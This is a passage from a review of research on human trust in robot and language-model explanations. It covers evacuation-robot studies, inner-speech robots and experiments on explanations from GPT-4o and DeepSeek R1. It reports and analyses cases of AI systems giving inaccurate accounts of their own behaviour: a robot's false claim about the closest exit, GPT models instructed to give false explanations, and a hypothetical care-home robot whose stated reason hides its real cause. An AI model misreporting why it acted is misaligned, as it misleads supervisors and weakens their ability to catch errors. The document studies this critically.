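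The evidence on prediction is also stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, so a cautious threshold for significance would be 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The gains in prediction from the planner display (p = 0.004) and from both displays (p = 0.002) meet that threshold. The p-values for the gains in trust range from 0.019 to 0.030, so none of those gains meets it.

Both displays came directly from the components that chose the robot's actions, which is rarely true of a language model's sentence. The researchers also did not compare the ratings with how often the robot succeeded, so the higher trust may have been either more accurate or less accurate.

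### Following a robot out of the building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports the best-known experiment on reliance on robots. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a guide robot to a conference room, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

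Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through. They all followed it, even when it had performed badly earlier. People questioned the robot only when it also made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

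The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. People in a university experiment may also assume that nobody will let them get hurt, which would make them more willing to follow a robot than they would be in a real fire. The result has held up in at least one later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people and about 95% followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit.

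These experiments show how strongly people may rely on a robot before it gives any reason. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested the effect of adding one. They recruited 240 people online for a simulated office, where a robot led each person to a meeting room by a pointless detour. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran one way and the robot offered to lead the person the other way. The "no message" figure below comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

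| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

According to the paper's abstract, even uninformative messages had an effect, but the increase from 22% to 25% could easily be due to chance. The difference between the bare request and the message about the closest exit was statistically significant.

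The most persuasive reason, that the robot knew the closest exit, was also misleading. The two exits were equally far away, and the program always sent the robot to the right-hand one, so no such knowledge affected where it went. Even though people had just seen the robot get lost in an office, the false reason doubled the share who followed the robot.

People's reports differed from their behaviour here too. Across the four messages, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up in its corridor. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds.

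Giving more reasons did not persuade more people. In a second experiment, a long message added that the robot knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. It persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short version, and the evacuation took about seven seconds longer.

### Robots that talk while they work

Speech may also soften the effect of a visible fault. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) compares people's trust in faulty and fault-free robots. Trust did not differ significantly when the robots spoke, but in a second experiment without speech, the faulty behaviour significantly reduced it. A significant result in only one of the two experiments is weak evidence that speech made the difference. If speech did, it made people less responsive to a sign that the robot was unreliable.

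At the University of Palermo, Arianna Pipitone, Antonio Chella and colleagues have built robots that voice "inner speech", talking to themselves aloud as they work. *What robots want?* (2021) describes a trial in which a single participant and the humanoid robot Pepper worked together under rules of table etiquette. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021), Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues then gave a group of people questionnaires before and after they worked with such a robot. The participants' trust and their sense that the robot was human-like both rose.

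A rise in trust ratings could come from the robot's self-talk or simply from spending time with the robot. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, added a control group, which can separate the two. The researchers also argue that self-talk makes a robot more transparent, but a trust questionnaire cannot test that, because ratings could rise just as much for self-talk that had no effect on the robot's movements.

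In LeMasurier (2024), people trusted robots that predicted a problem and explained it in advance more than robots that explained a failure after it happened, and they found the advance explanations clearer. Part of that trust may be deserved, since a robot that foresees a problem is more capable than one that doesn't.

### Reasons that people doubt

People do not accept everything a robot says. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, showed 292 Americans a picture of either a person or a small Nao robot with a box of cookies. Participants read that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. Some read a plain offer of a cookie, and others read that they would also receive two dollars for eating it.

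On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the plausibility of the story about friends at 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found it, the less they trusted the speaker, the more they suspected bad intentions, and the less likely they were to take the cookie.

The researchers measured how plausible participants found the story but did not vary its plausibility. Participants rated it after deciding about the cookie, so some who had refused may have rated the story less plausible to justify their choice. Participants also saw a picture and read a few lines of text instead of meeting a robot.

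Even if the effect is real, it offers little protection against the unfaithful reasons that current robots give, because those reasons sound plausible. The idea of a robot having a meal and friends is absurd, but a sensible driver would say "I'm slowing down for the pedestrian."

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found that adding explanations to GPT-4o's plans made no significant difference to people's trust. They had 30 people judge written plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. The plans came from a conventional planner, which was always right, and from GPT-4o, which was right half the time. People rated their trust in the conventional planner at 5.7 out of 7 and in GPT-4o at 4.0, and the gap widened once they learned which plans were correct.

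People judged an average of 1.76 plans out of 2 correctly with explanations, compared with 1.52 without. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and included in each a verdict on whether the plan was right. The explanation group read this verdict before judging the plan, while the comparison group judged first. Even after reading the answer, the explanation group misjudged about one plan in eight.

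The experiment is therefore good evidence that correctness affects trust, but weak evidence about the explanations a planner generates for its own choices. With 30 people, it could also have missed a modest effect.

The study's participants found out immediately whether each plan worked. People who live with a robot often do too, since they can see whether it brought the cup. But they almost never find out whether the reason it gave was the real one. Experience can therefore correct their trust in the robot's work without changing their trust in its explanations.

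### Experiments on language models without a body

Several experiments used text on a screen, with no robot, and measured people's reliance on right and wrong answers separately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The study had five groups of 25 people.

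| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, both the model's reasoning and the one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The table supports this only for the one-sided arguments. The model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

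People who saw arguments for and against an answer were the most accurate at judging wrong answers, but across all answers they were only as accurate as people who saw the full reasoning (60.4% in both groups). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could produce a difference of seven points.

Another result is more relevant to robots. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 56.5% of the time for the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 generated before answering, and 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments. A different model wrote those arguments after the answer was fixed, so they played no part in producing it.

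People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the original reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Badly written reasoning can be a useful warning, which a fluent rewrite would remove.

A larger experiment supports the concern about one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with supporting details, which the researchers call an explanation, and some came with links to sources.

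| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without an explanation, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer and made people less curious. When a right answer came without sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one. A supervisor who stops asking questions after hearing a reason would lose the best chance of finding out that the reason was wrong.

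Neither experiment tested whether people react to a reason that misreports how the system worked. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Why Would You Suggest That?*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest news headlines and explain them in different ways, and sometimes told the model to give a false explanation. When 99 people rated the responses one at a time, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types of explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they trusted the false explanations less.

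People usually hear a robot's reason on its own, so the first result is more relevant. However, the researchers assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasoning, which they acknowledge is uncertain. They also measured stated trust but did not record whether anyone acted on it.

### Two robots with the same sentence

None of these experiments gave people reasons from a robot that a replacement test had shown to be unfaithful, then measured how much people relied on those reasons. Someone may have run such an experiment elsewhere. Nayyar and colleagues came close unintentionally, because their robot's remark about the closest exit could not have determined its route. But the remark gave people a reason to follow the robot more than it explained the robot's choice, and no group heard a faithful reason for comparison.

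Robots A and B both say that the apple is the only food, but only A acts on the sentence. Listeners who hear identical words will trust both robots equally, so an experiment that compares trust ratings would not distinguish A from B. The difference appears when someone relies on the explanation to change what the robot does.

An experimenter could let people correct the robot's text to "the cup holds the only food" and then bet on what the robot will pick up. If robot A takes the cup whenever it doesn't take the apple, people who bet on the cup would win 95% of the time with A and 5% of the time with B. The size of their bets would measure how much they relied on the text, and their losses with B would measure what the unfaithful reason cost them.

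### A blocked doorway

A hypothetical case shows how the harm could arise outside a laboratory. A robot that carries hot soup in a care home has a policy that has learned to stop for dark shapes, and the staff wear dark uniforms. Whenever a staff member stands in the doorway, the robot stops and says, "I'm waiting because the doorway is blocked." The doorway is blocked, and the explanation matches the motion every time, but the robot stops because of the dark uniform.

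One day a resident in a pale dressing gown stands in the doorway. The supervisor has heard the robot's reason many times, so she expects it to wait and doesn't press the stop button. The robot drives on and spills the soup. When asked why it drove on, it says the doorway was clear.

The engineer can now plausibly blame the language model for failing to recognise a blocked doorway. She trains the model on thousands of pictures of people in doorways, and its descriptions become more accurate, but the policy still stops only for dark shapes. The better descriptions may convince her that she has fixed the fault. DeepThinkVLA's more accurate statements likewise did not improve its success rate.

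The supervisor faces a trade-off, because a robot's stated reason can also prevent needless interruptions. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and is about to do something wrong on 50 of them.

| | No reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions the supervisor lets through, of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Right actions the supervisor interrupts, of 950 | 95 | 38 |

With these invented numbers, giving a reason prevents 57 interruptions but lets ten more errors through. That is worthwhile if an error is less harmful than 5.7 interruptions, as it might be when the robot delivers clean towels, but not when it delivers hot soup. A designer who measured only how smoothly people worked with the robot would notice the drop in interruptions but miss the extra errors.

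### What might help the listener

Showing sources had the clearest benefit in the text experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but adding an explanation raised it back to 77%. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. Even so, sources raised average confidence after wrong answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, so a link can reassure people who don't check it.

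A robot's equivalent of a source would be a camera image or a log entry. But in the care home, a picture of the doorway would have confirmed the robot's unfaithful reason every time before the accident.

Visible contradictions in an explanation also help people reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers did not plant them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The monitors that compare a car's words with its path could similarly warn the passenger when the two disagree. They would have given no warning in the care home, where words and motion matched until the accident.

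Giving arguments for and against an action would suit a robot that proposes a plan and waits for approval. It could say, for example, that the cup looks empty but that it cannot see inside. This is less practical when time is short, as the slower evacuation with the long message suggests.

Telling people how uncertain a system is has had mixed results. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Kim and colleagues report that some ways of expressing a language model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others don't. A robot would also need to separate uncertainty about its surroundings from uncertainty about why it acted. For example, it may have 95% confidence that a doorway is blocked but no way to tell whether that made it stop.

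A robot could therefore say where its explanation came from, for instance by adding "this is my guess from the camera images" to an account it composed afterwards. None of the robot experiments above tested such a label. It might work, or people might take it as another sign that the robot is careful, as they seem to have done with sources they didn't open. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to develop evacuation robots that actively help people judge how far to trust them.

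People can also test a robot's reasons when it is safe. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study adjusted their trust when they learned which plans were correct, and users could get similar feedback on a robot's explanation by changing the situation it describes. For example, the care-home staff could have filled the robot's bowls with cold water and hung a white sheet in the doorway.
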